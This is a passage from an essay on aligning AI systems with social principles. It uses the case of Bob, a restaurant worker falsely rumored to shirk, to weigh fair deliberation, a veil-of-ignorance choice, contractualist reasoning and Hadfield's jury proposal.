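Gabriel addresses the possibility that a majority is wrong by asking how people arrived at a principle. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he wrote with many others, suggests that AI systems should follow principles that people reach through a fair process of social deliberation and actively endorse. These principles could vary somewhat with local customs. The approval that Bob's colleagues give each other doesn't meet this standard, because nobody discussed the rule and Bob had no say in it.

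A fair process wouldn't necessarily protect Bob. Suppose the staff chose a rule behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which of them would be the innocent outcast. Each would have a one in 20 chance of gaining nothing. If refusing suspected shirkers raised everyone else's monthly gain from 4 to more than about 4.21, people who cared only about their average gain would accept the rule, even knowing that one of them would get nothing.

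*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests building AI systems that can reason as contractualists, by looking for terms that everyone affected could accept. Bob could reasonably object to a rule that lets his colleagues exclude him because of a rumor, since they could refuse real shirkers almost as effectively if they let people answer the accusation first. A system that reasons this way could respect the staff's disapproval of shirking without accepting their verdict on Bob.

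Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable. Hadfield suggests using something like a jury to help align AI systems, with 12 ordinary people assessing an action. Jurors from Bob's restaurant would understand what covering a shift means there, but all of them would have heard the rumor. Choosing jurors who haven't heard it would mean bringing in people from elsewhere, who would have to learn about Bob from the people who believe it.
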